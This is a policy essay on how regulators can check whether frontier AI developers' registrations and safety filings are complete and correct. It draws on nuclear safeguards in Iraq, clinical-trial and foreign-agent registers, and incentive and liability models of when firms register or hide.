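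*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It lists which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law's early years, and it concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models. California therefore has work to do both in determining which companies are covered and in checking whether their filings are true.

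### Iraq's declarations

The terms correctness and completeness come from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out to make sure states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A state declares its material, and inspectors count fuel assemblies, measure samples, compare the results with the operator's records, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. Pierre Goldschmidt, then the agency's head of safeguards, wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1999) that these traditional methods mainly tested correctness and "tacitly assumed" that the state had declared everything. Inspectors on routine visits could go only to specified points in declared facilities, so they had little chance of finding an activity that used none of the declared material.

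Iraq showed that assumption was weak. On 27 November 1990 the IAEA announced that its inspectors had accounted for all the material under safeguards there, a British minister told Parliament a week later (Hansard 1990). After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider rights, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a weapon.

Thorne, who led one of the inspection missions, described the search in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Before the war, inspectors had visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the areas Iraq had declared took up little more than a quarter of the site. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. It had imported some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and produced some at home as a by-product of making fertilizer.

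Iraq said that a site called Tarmiya made transformers, but the first inspection team noticed that the site had used far more power than that work would explain. Intelligence photographs then showed Iraqi workers digging up large buried discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. Neither clue came from auditing the material Iraq had declared.

Checks on the declared material were not foolproof either. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to turn its safeguarded, highly enriched uranium into a weapon, according to a history on exportcontrols.info. The programme became known only after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected in 1995. The inspectors' statement in November 1990 could have been accurate when they made it, even though Iraq intended to divert the same material later.

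The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 by approving the model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that accepts one must provide information on everything from its uranium mines to its nuclear waste, including related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors gain short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site and can take environmental samples in more places. The IAEA Bulletin explains that a nuclear programme needs particular equipment and infrastructure and leaves traces in the environment, so inspectors can compare these signs with what the state says it is doing.

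Completeness is still much harder to establish. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The same limit applied to 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. By June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, according to the IAEA.

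The agency also gathers a lot of evidence itself. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Satellite images are especially useful for checking whether a state's declaration is complete, because they can show places the state never declared. The agency's nearly 1,400 cameras mostly help confirm what happens to material it already knows about.

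AI regulators are closer to the position of nuclear inspectors before 1991. A New York official will know only what a developer chose to file and publish, and SB 53 gives California little more. The comparison has limits, since uranium leaves physical traces that a computer program does not, and a company that makes an honest mistake about a threshold is different from a government building a bomb. But orderly records that omit the most important item can mislead both kinds of authority.

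### Counting missing reports

A register makes it possible to count the people who should have reported but did not. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to post the results there within a year of completion.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used data downloaded from the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019. It excluded trials that the law did not cover, trials that were not yet due and trials with official permission to report late, which left 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors submitted results within the one-year deadline for 1,722 of these trials (40.9%), submitted them late for 964 and submitted nothing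 for 1,523 (about 36%).

The researchers could calculate these shares because the sponsors had already registered the trials. Without registration, they could have counted the results that sponsors posted but not those that were missing. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of them fall outside the reporting law. The researchers therefore also needed each trial's type and completion date to work out whether its sponsor owed results and when.

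A newer count suggests some improvement. The FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the site. The comparable 2019 figure is the 36% that had submitted nothing, not the 59% that had missed the deadline. The FDA's method may have differed, so the true change could be smaller or larger than six percentage points.

A count of missing reports does not show why they are missing. DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about twelve times higher for sponsors running many trials than for smaller ones, and about three times higher for companies than for sponsors outside industry and the US government. This pattern suggests that many late sponsors lacked the staff or habits to meet a deadline. It doesn't rule out concealment in particular cases, and the FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable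 results.

The count does not make anyone report, either. DeVito and colleagues thought weak enforcement was the likely cause of the poor record. According to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's briefing, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and followed up with a formal notice only eight times, without imposing a fine. In October, the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*).

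But the register did make it easy to follow up. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Because the register is public, outsiders can also apply pressure. The Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, run from the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. Outsiders could not do this with the confidential registers of AI models proposed by McKernon and colleagues and by Hadfield's earlier article. An official would have to do the counting and decide whether to publish the count.

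New York's published list of developers will be enough to count only some kinds of missing documents. If the list has eight developers, an official can look for eight safety frameworks. To count missing release reports, the official would also need a list of models and their release dates, which the disclosure statement doesn't require. Missing incident reports are even harder to count, because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents. An official can tell that a report is late only by learning about the incident some other way.

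### Filings that say little or disagree

A developer can file on time and still tell the authority almost nothing. The European Medicines Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) confirms that the European Union requires sponsors of drug trials to post a summary of their results within a year, with a version for lay readers. According to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, of the first 234 trials due under the current rules, sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and did not publish substantive results for the other 98.

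Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) reports that some clinical trial sponsors had uploaded summaries that left out the number of participants or the main outcome, or had blacked out the data. An automated check for an uploaded file would count those sponsors as having reported. An authority therefore has to specify what a filing must contain, and someone has to read it.

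An authority usually needs a second account of the same facts to check whether a filing is true. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared entries on the register with articles about the same trials in leading medical journals. They looked at phase III trials, which are large, late-stage studies of a treatment, and found at least one discrepancy in the results of 74% of them. A discrepancy may be trivial, and it doesn't show which version is wrong, but an official can use it to decide where to ask questions.

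McKernon and colleagues point to a stricter model in the Federal Select Agent Program, the American system for dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register and describe their security measures, and inspectors then check on site that the information is correct. The inspectors would not find an unregistered laboratory unless something led them to it.

AI filings also contain numbers that depend on a developer's judgement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Under OpenAI's rule it scores 80%, but a developer that counted refusals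 as failures would report 30%. Both figures would be true, but an official who compared them without knowing the rules would wrongly conclude that they showed different levels of capability.

The European Commission can now demand documents from providers and run its own evaluations, but Martino Lena argues that access is not enough while providers decide which judgements to disclose. She proposes an official list of the points at which providers must explain their choices. The list would make filings easier to compare, but it would do little to help the Commission find a model that a provider had not mentioned.

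### Estimating what a register misses

An authority can test a register's completeness by comparing it with a list that someone else compiled. Researchers have done this for trials that supported FDA approvals. For neuropsychiatric drugs, sponsors had registered 65 of 101 such trials before the 2007 law applied and all 41 afterwards, according to *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. For high-risk heart devices, registration rose from 24 of 48 trials to 115 of 117, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials that supported FDA approval*.

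These figures probably overstate how well the register works. A company has to show the FDA its main trials to win approval, and McDermott notes that applicants must also certify that they have complied with the registration and reporting rules. If a company abandoned a drug after a bad trial, there would be no approval for researchers to check. The near-perfect figures show that companies comply when registration is tied to something they want, but they are much weaker evidence about trials that never led to a product.

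With two lists, an authority can also estimate how many models it has missed altogether. Suppose developers have registered 40 models. A research group that hasn't seen the register compiles its own list of 30, and 24 models appear on both. The register therefore includes 24 of the researchers' 30 models, or 80%. If it includes the same share of all the models that exist, the total is:

total = (registered × independently listed) ÷ on both lists = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

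Ten models are therefore unregistered, including six that the researchers found and four that are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next.

With such small numbers, chance could make the estimate wrong by about five models in either direction, although the total can't be below the 46 models already known. Clerical errors could also distort the estimate. If the researchers failed to match three registered models because they knew them only by their code names, the overlap would fall to 21 and the estimate would rise to 57.

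A more serious problem is that the method assumes an unregistered model is as likely as a registered one to appear on the researchers' list. A firm that hides from the authority will probably avoid publicity as well. Suppose there are 20 secret models in addition to the 50. Neither list includes them, so the estimate is still 50, although the true total is 70. Where firms have a reason to hide, an authority should treat the result as a minimum.

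The estimate can also be too high. If the researchers worked mainly from tips about unregistered models, only 15 of their 30 models might be on the register, and the formula would give 80.

The six unregistered models that the researchers found may be more useful than the estimate, because an official can ask their developers why they did not register them. Some of these models may be below the threshold. An authority without a register could run a similar comparison, using developers' published release reports as its first list, but both lists would then probably miss unreleased models.

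### Outside evidence about AI developers

Public releases are the easiest source to use. An official can see which models are on sale and ask for missing paperwork, and researchers can roughly estimate how much compute the models took to train. Sometimes a release also reveals an earlier, unreleased model, for example when a developer mentions that a larger system produced the training data. Otherwise, releases reveal nothing about models kept inside a company. The register that McKernon and colleagues proposed would not have to include such models either. Their proposal would also let a developer keep entries for only the most capable models in a family, so a model's absence would not always be suspicious.

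Chip sales records can show which companies are able to train a frontier model. At the chip speed used in the earlier example, 5,000 Nvidia H100s running for a year would perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations. An authority that knew a company had no other chips could rule out a run above 10^26 operations in that year. Sales records are much weaker evidence that a company did train such a model, because it could have used the same chips to serve customers. Resale and rental also make it hard to know who is using a chip two years after the sale.

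Power use has a similar weakness. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, the example developer's 50,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. A utility would notice that. But the load at Tarmiya was suspicious because a transformer factory shouldn't have needed it, whereas data centres normally use a lot of electricity. Power records could help to find a large undeclared data centre, but they are unlikely to show what is happening inside it.

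A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, has more information. It knows the customer's name, the number of chips and the length of the booking, and a customer that reserves 50,000 connected chips for two months is probably training a large model. These records could alert an authority to a model that is never released to the public. They would not cover a developer that owns its data centres. A developer could also divide its work among several providers, so an authority would have to combine their records.

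An audit could go further if the auditor checked all of a company's computing and not only the models it had declared. The method would resemble nuclear accounting, in which inspectors look for material left unexplained by the records. The example developer's 50,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year. Suppose the developer recorded 67 million for the declared training run, 250 million for serving customers and 60 million for smaller experiments. That leaves 61 million chip-hours, enough for a second model of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. The chips may have been idle or broken during those hours, but the auditor would know to ask about them.

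An audit that only compares a company's safety framework with its treatment of declared models mostly tests correctness, and would miss a model the company never declared. How well Illinois's yearly audits test completeness will depend on whether auditors ask for records of all large training runs. Because the company keeps those records, auditors also need grounds to trust them, and can compare them with power bills or cloud invoices.

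Giving government testers access could also reveal unreleased models, but that access often depends on the developer's consent. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. She also reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A resident team would be more likely than a visiting one to learn of an internal model, at least in laboratories the authority knew about.

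Employees are the most direct source on a model that a company has never released. They may know that it exists, what it can do and why the company left it out of its filings, none of which a chip invoice would show. Hussein Kamel's defection brought out this kind of inside information about Iraq's crash programme, but only five years after the programme began. California's whistleblower protections and the Commission's reporting tool could bring such information out sooner. But an authority can't control when tips arrive, and if none do, it can't conclude that there is nothing to report.

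## When it pays a firm to register

Tips, audits and chip records all affect how likely an authority is to find an unregistered developer. A developer deciding whether to register can weigh that likelihood against the cost of obeying the law. A simple model of this decision shows what would persuade a reluctant developer to register, and why the fines enforcing registration must be much heavier when the safety duties apply only to registered developers.

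### Four choices

Suppose a law imposes both automatic safety duties and a duty to register. Complying with the safety duties costs a developer C a year, and registering costs r. The authority fines a developer F for breaching the safety duties and f for failing to register. It has a chance p₀ of catching an unregistered developer and p₁ of catching a registered developer that breaches its safety duties. Normally p₁ is higher, because the authority knows whom to check.

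The developer can register or hide, and it can comply with the safety duties or breach them. Assume it picks the cheapest combination, with each fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For illustration, let C be $20 million, r $0.1 million, F $100 million, f $0.4 million and p₁ 60%. The smaller fine, f, is close to a year of New York's daily penalty, while F is closer to a European fine than an American one.

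| Choice | Expected cost | $ million if p₀ is 15% | $ million if p₀ is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and comply | r + C | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| Register and breach | r + p₁F | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Hide and breach | p₀(F + f) | 15.06 | 30.12 |
| Hide and comply | C + p₀f | 20.06 | 20.12 |

When p₀ is 15%, hiding and breaching is about $5 million cheaper than registering and complying, so the developer hides. Suppose the authority then publishes its register, and customers start to report unregistered suppliers. If this raises p₀ to 30%, the cost of hiding and breaching doubles, and registering and complying becomes the cheapest choice.

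In general, registering and complying is cheapest when three conditions hold:

- C ≤ p₁F. Otherwise a registered developer would save money by breaching its safety duties.
- r + C ≤ p₀(F + f). Otherwise the developer would do better to hide and breach.
- r ≤ p₀f. Otherwise it would do better to comply with the safety duties without registering.

With these figures, the developer neither registers nor does the safety work if p₀ is below 20%. Between 20% and 25% it does the safety work but doesn't register, and above 25% it does both. Most of the public benefit comes from reaching 20%, where the threat of the large fine starts to outweigh the cost of the safety work. The small fine mainly affects whether a developer that already does the safety work also registers.

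### Better detection or bigger fines

Checking registered developers more closely would not lead unregistered ones to register. A developer that plans to comply has no reason to mind the checks, but one that plans to breach would raise its expected fine from about $15 million to $60 million by registering. The authority in the example checks registered developers more than it needs to, since a 20% chance of being caught would be enough to make them comply. It could move some staff to looking for unregistered developers. If both groups then faced a 30% chance of being caught, registering and complying would still be the cheapest choice.

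A legislature could raise the fines instead. With p₀ at 15%, the fine for not registering would have to rise from $0.4 million to $34 million, or the fine for a breach from $100 million to about $134 million.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar calculation for India's data protection law. It assumes a yearly compliance cost of 100 million rupees, a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. On these figures, a firm would comply if the chance of a breach occurring and officials punishing it were above about 3%. The work concludes that the weak point is the authority's capacity to detect breaches rather than the size of the fine. That is right where fines are far larger than compliance costs. But if the fine were only $1 million, as in New York for a first violation, a developer that cared only about money would not spend $20 million to comply,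 even if detection were certain.

The model also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that registration makes a breach easier to detect. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that adding documents to a process the provider controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that the regulator has to prove non-compliance while the provider holds most of the information.

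If p₁ were 15%, the same as p₀, registering and breaching would cost a developer $15.1 million. Raising the fine for not registering to $0.7 million would then make registering and breaching the cheapest choice, so developers would all register but still ignore their safety duties.

### When the duties bind only registrants

Under a registration-dependent duty, hiding costs a developer only p₀f, which is $60,000 when p₀ is 15%. Better detection alone would not solve this, because even a developer that was certain to be caught would pay $0.4 million to avoid spending $20.1 million. For registering to be worthwhile, the fine must be at least:

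f = (r + C) ÷ p₀ = 20.1 ÷ 0.15 = 134

That is $134 million, compared with $34 million when the duties are automatic. The $100 million difference equals F, because automatic duties also expose a hidden developer to the fine for a breach.

A legislature could fine non-registration this heavily, but a developer that hid anyway would have no legal reason to do any safety work. Under automatic duties, it might do the work and only neglect to file. If the authority could force any hidden developer it found to register, hiding would be less attractive, but the developer would keep whatever it had saved until then.

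Another approach is to reward registration. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) discusses giving developers immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosures. In the example, with p₀ at 15%, a benefit worth just over $5 million a year would persuade the developer to register if its duties were automatic. If its duties depended on registration, the benefit would have to be about $20 million a year. Immunity could easily be worth that much to a large company, but it would also remove one of the company's reasons to be careful.

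### Liability and prior regulation

Economists have studied a related choice between regulation, which sets rules before an accident, and liability, which makes a firm pay for harm afterwards. Automatic safety duties are a form of regulation, since a developer can breach them without hurting anyone. But fines for breaching them, like liability, deter a firm only if it expects to be caught and has the money to pay.

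Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points: whether firms or officials know more about the risks, whether firms could pay for the harm they cause, whether they might never be sued, and what each approach costs to run. A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses a firm's decision under liability as choosing the spending on care, x, that minimises

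x + a(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here a(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The last term means the firm pays for the harm or loses everything it has, whichever is less. Suppose a firm with $2 billion in assets could cause $10 billion of harm, and the chance of a lawsuit is 50%. It will take only as much care as it would if it were certain to pay $1 billion for an accident.

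Regulation avoids this problem in the model, but the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Shavell finds that it is often best to set a lower standard for everyone and use liability to push the more dangerous firms beyond it. If firms are so poor or so hard to sue that liability can't do this, regulation alone works just as well. Immunity for registered developers would remove liability's extra pressure on the most dangerous ones.

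Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason for combining liability with safety regulation. Under negligence law, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the firm may not know in advance how much care the court will expect. An earlier version of the paper, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), shows that firms take too little care when they are very uncertain about this standard and too much when they are only slightly uncertain.

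Suppose, for example, that a developer spends $20 million on safety, which is the ideal amount for society because spending $1 million more would reduce the expected harm by exactly $1 million. The remaining expected harm is $10 million, and the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find its precautions inadequate. Spending another $1 million would save the developer $0.5 million by reducing the harm, and would also lower its chance of losing in court.

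If the court might demand any level of precaution from zero to $40 million, with all levels equally likely, spending an extra $1 million cuts the developer's chance of losing by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $0.25 million. The total saving is $0.75 million, less than the extra $1 million, so the developer spends less than the ideal amount. If the court would instead demand between $18 million and $22 million, the same spending cuts the chance of losing by 25 percentage points. The total saving is then $3 million, so the developer spends more than the ideal amount.

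In this model, a minimum standard makes firms take more care, so it helps when they are very unsure what a court would expect. That probably describes frontier AI, where courts have few precedents. The minimum should still be below the ideal level of care, because liability will push firms beyond the minimum. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine liability with regulation when compensation can't fully make up for the harm, as with death or serious injury.

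These models mostly leave out firms that hide from the regulator. In Shavell's model, a firm must meet the standard before it can do business, and Kolstad and colleagues assume that the agency enforces its standard with certainty. If some developers can escape the regulator, the case for keeping liability as well is stronger, because a serious accident may expose a developer that never registered.

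In the European Union, liability law will only partly support the AI Act. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025, but strict liability for defective products will extend to software from December 2026. Claimants will still have to prove that the product was defective and caused their loss.

### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

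Automatic duties can discourage a developer that has already broken them from registering. Suppose the example developer hid for a year and now wants to comply. If registering would reveal the past breach, the developer would certainly owe $100.4 million. The expected fine for staying hidden is $15.06 million, so the developer will probably not register.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses lower penalties for people who report their own violations. An authority can charge them roughly what they would have expected to pay by staying silent. In the example, a $15 million penalty for developers that confess would make confessing slightly cheaper than hiding. Breaking the rules would cost about the same as before, and the authority would not have to spend money finding the developers that confessed.

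However, the discount would not make the developer comply from the start, because $15 million is still less than the $20 million cost of the safety work. The authority would have to raise p₀ as well. If p₀ were 30%, the authority could charge about $30 million for a confession, and the developer would do better to comply from the start. A standing amnesty would be worse than the discount, since a developer could break the rules for a year, confess and pay nothing. A single amnesty soon after a law takes effect carries less risk, provided developers do not expect another.

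Existing promises of leniency can be vague. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) quotes one regulator's policy of taking self-reporting "into account when deciding how to respond". A company deciding whether to reveal a breach that could cost it $100 million would want to know how much leniency to expect.

Liability creates a similar problem, because a developer that studies the harm its models cause may produce evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds this especially worrying for frontier AI because the developers have most of the expertise needed to understand the risks. One of his suggestions is to charge a developer extra damages if it harmed someone and failed to discover and disclose the incident. This raises the penalty for silence relative to reporting without reducing what the developer owes for the original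 harm.

### Reputation and honest mistakes

The model leaves out the customers and staff a developer might lose if the public learned of a breach. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose in court. In the example, an additional loss of about $34 million would make the developer do the safety work even if p₀ stayed at 15%. Reputation may matter less to a company that sells only to a few businesses. It may also matter less when the duties depend on registration, because news that a developer failed to register is less damaging than news that it skipped safety tests.

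The calculation also changes if a developer is unsure whether the law covers it. Suppose p₀ is 30%, but the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance that its model is over the threshold. This doubt cuts its expected cost of doing nothing from $30.12 million back to $15.06 million, which cancels the effect of doubling the chance of detection, so the developer does nothing.

Clearer definitions and official advice on borderline cases would reduce developers' doubt about whether the law covers them. The authority could also let an unsure developer file without admitting that it is covered. Neither these measures nor larger fines would affect a developer that has never heard of the law. A letter from the authority might, if the authority had the developer's contact details.

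### Firms that cannot pay and harms too large to fine

Some developers could not pay a $100 million fine. If a developer has $50 million in assets and p₀ is 30%, hiding and breaching has an expected cost of at most $15 million, so it hides. At that level of detection, the fine deters only developers with at least $67 million in assets. The revenue thresholds in American laws exclude the smallest companies, but a company with $500 million in revenue can still have few assets if it spends more than it earns.

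Even the richest developers could not pay for the worst accidents. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose among three safety programmes. Under strict liability, where it must pay for any harm however careful it was, its choices look like this:

| Safety programme | Cost of programme | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to developer | Expected cost to society |
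|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one would be much better for society. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence liability for such cases, because a careful developer may then owe nothing. That rule could persuade this developer to choose the advanced programme, which would cost $50 million if a court accepted it as reasonable care. But the developer would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme, even if doing so guaranteed that it would owe nothing, because the basic programme costs it at most $60 million in total.

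A regulator could require the comprehensive programme and fine the developer for not having it. If strict liability still applied, the expected fine would have to exceed $145 million, the difference in the developer's costs between the basic and comprehensive programmes. The actual fine would need to be about $242 million if the chance of detection were 60%, or about $967 million if it were 15%. The developer could pay either amount, and both are far less than $200 billion. A fine imposed before any harm occurs only has to outweigh what the developer saves by skipping precautions, so it can deter the developer even when nobody could pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan, who argued in 2024 that it might be too early for such regulation, now calls for it urgently.

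Others would change liability to address the same problem. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests legally requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. The insurer would have its own reasons to check the developers' safety work. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, accepts that insurance can also make firms less careful. A developer that hides from the authority would presumably not buy the insurance either, so the requirement would not replace the search for unregistered firms.

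An article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability" for frontier firms, which would presumably make them share costs that one of them could not meet. Each firm would then have some reason to report a rival that neglected safety. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes making a developer pay for the uninsurable risks it has created once its system causes a smaller, related harm. The developer could still afford to pay at that point, but the plan works only if a small accident happens before a catastrophic one.

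### Firms that everyone already knows

The chance of catching an unregistered developer, p₀, is the chance that the authority learns of the developer multiplied by the chance that it then proves a breach. If these are 25% and 60%, p₀ is 15%. A public register that doubled the chance of learning about the developer would raise p₀ to 30%.

The authority already knows about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so their p₀ is 60% with or without a register. Hiding and breaching would cost them about $60 million, three times as much as complying. A register therefore does little to change how today's few frontier developers behave.

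But a famous company can still hide a model that only its own staff use. Its chance of being caught might be 15% or less, and if the register lists companies, as New York's does, the company would not owe the fine for not registering.

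## Evidence from registers that rely on people coming forward

The incentive model predicts that people will stay off a register if joining has drawbacks and nobody is likely to notice their absence. American registers of foreign governments' agents, lobbyists, company owners and people who rent out their homes for short stays provide some evidence on this. The authorities mostly wait for people to register themselves, so counting the people who should have registered but didn't requires another source of information.

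### Foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) allows people to lobby or do public relations for a foreign government if they disclose it. An agent must register with the Justice Department within 10 days of making an agreement with a foreign client, then report activities and payments every six months. Wilfully failing to register can bring up to five years in prison. An agent who never registers files none of the later reports and has no file for inspectors to check, so in practice the Act works much like a registration-dependent duty.

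In its *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016), the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that active registrations had fallen from a peak of 916 in 1987 to 360 in 2014. Officials suspected two causes: the fees the department began charging in 1993, and a 1995 law that let lobbyists for foreign companies register under the less demanding rules for ordinary lobbyists. The auditors could not confirm either.

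The auditors also could not say how many agents were missing. The registration unit's eight staff searched publications, websites and lobbying reports for unregistered agents. Over ten years they sent about 130 letters to people who might have needed to register, and 38 of the recipients turned out to have that duty and then registered. That is a fairly high success rate, but it is weak evidence about agents whose work never appeared in public. The unit also had no power to make a suspected agent hand over information, and the auditors acknowledged that it had "no easy independent way to know" when someone had a duty to register.

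The audit's best-known figure, that 62% of new registrations were late, is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from 8 of 13 files, in a sample that the auditors chose partly for risk. The late filings arrived between 7 and 343 days after the deadline. The figure also excludes agents who never registered.

### What prosecution changed

Between 1966 and 2015 the department brought only seven criminal cases under the Act. In 2017, prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, who had managed Donald Trump's presidential campaign, with offences that included failing to disclose his work for a pro-Russian party in Ukraine.

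*Foreign Agents Registration Act Registration Increases* (DeLacy, 2018) reports that new registrations rose from 69 in 2016 to 102 in 2017. Partway through 2019, the Department of Justice projected 140 for that year. The increase could reflect more honesty or more foreign lobbying. *Origins and Purpose*, on the specialist website FARA.us, links the rise to wider concern about foreign interference after the 2016 election and to prominent prosecutions.

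Kim, Hurst and Siegel (2021), in *High-Profile Enforcement as an Effective Deterrence Mechanism*, tried to separate these explanations. They compared filings by foreign agents with filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the law for ordinary lobbyists, which had no similar scandal at the time. They could not observe hidden clients, so they looked for a sudden rise in clients new to the register. Until mid-2017, such clients made up roughly 5% to 10% of entries under both laws. After June 2017, when news of the Manafort investigation spread, their share rose to about 15% among foreign agents but stayed below 10% among other lobbyists.

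The average gap between starting work and filing grew from 139 days to 241, which suggests that the lobbying firms were disclosing clients they already had. If they had only just found these clients, they should have filed soon after starting work. Kim and colleagues also found no similar jump when earlier presidents took office.

Lobbyists told the researchers that the fee was trivial and the forms were simple. They wanted to avoid publicity about unpopular clients. The new clients tended to come from countries with worse human rights records, but only by about 0.25 points on a scale from roughly −2 to 5. Some lobbyists had probably just learned about a law they had ignored. The published version of the study, *Status-Amplified Deterrence*, partly credits law firms that mentioned the Manafort case when selling their advice.

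The comparison is weaker because lobbyists for foreign companies can often choose which of the two laws to register under, and some may have switched to FARA to be safe. Their clients would then appear new to the register even though the work had begun long before, just as if the lobbyists had been hiding it. But switching probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The published study, which covers a longer period, estimates that reported spending on lobbying for foreign governments rose by 56% over the four years after the indictment, according to Maryland Smith Research's *As DOJ Deprioritizes Foreign Lobbying Laws, Study Finds Enforcement Against Paul Manafort* (2025).

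### Enforcement since 2025

In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under the Act to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage", Inside Political Law's *Attorney General Issues Memorandum Regarding FARA Criminal Enforcement* (2025) reported. The registration unit was to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. The department started no significant new prosecutions that year, but registrations rose slightly, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026).

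Hurst predicted that lobbyists would report less. One year of figures does not refute him, because firms with a compliance routine may keep it for a while, and a count of registrations leaves out those who don't register. Lawyers also still advise caution. Saul Ewing points out that a later administration could prosecute, since the time limit is five years.

The policy has not been consistent either. In September 2025 President Trump told investigators to look into violations of the Act by some organisations and individuals with foreign ties. In May 2026, according to FARA.us, a jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, of failing to register. In August the department said it was considering a final rule that would widen exemptions for companies and law firms, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). It then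 issued a public reminder of the penalties. Inside Political Law said the reminder might signal tougher enforcement, but the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* described criminal enforcement as fairly quiet since the previous year.

Civil enforcement has a large gap. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in *Attorney General v. Wynn*, that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the foreign client. If a lobbyist works secretly for eight months and stops before the department notices, courts bound by that decision can no longer order the lobbyist to register. The department could still bring criminal charges, but it would have to prove that the lobbyist broke the law wilfully.

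An AI law could have the same gap. If the duty to register a model lasted only while the developer used it, a developer could run an unregistered model internally for eight months, replace it with a better one and no longer have to register the old one. The legislature could prevent this by stating that the duty continues until the developer registers the model.

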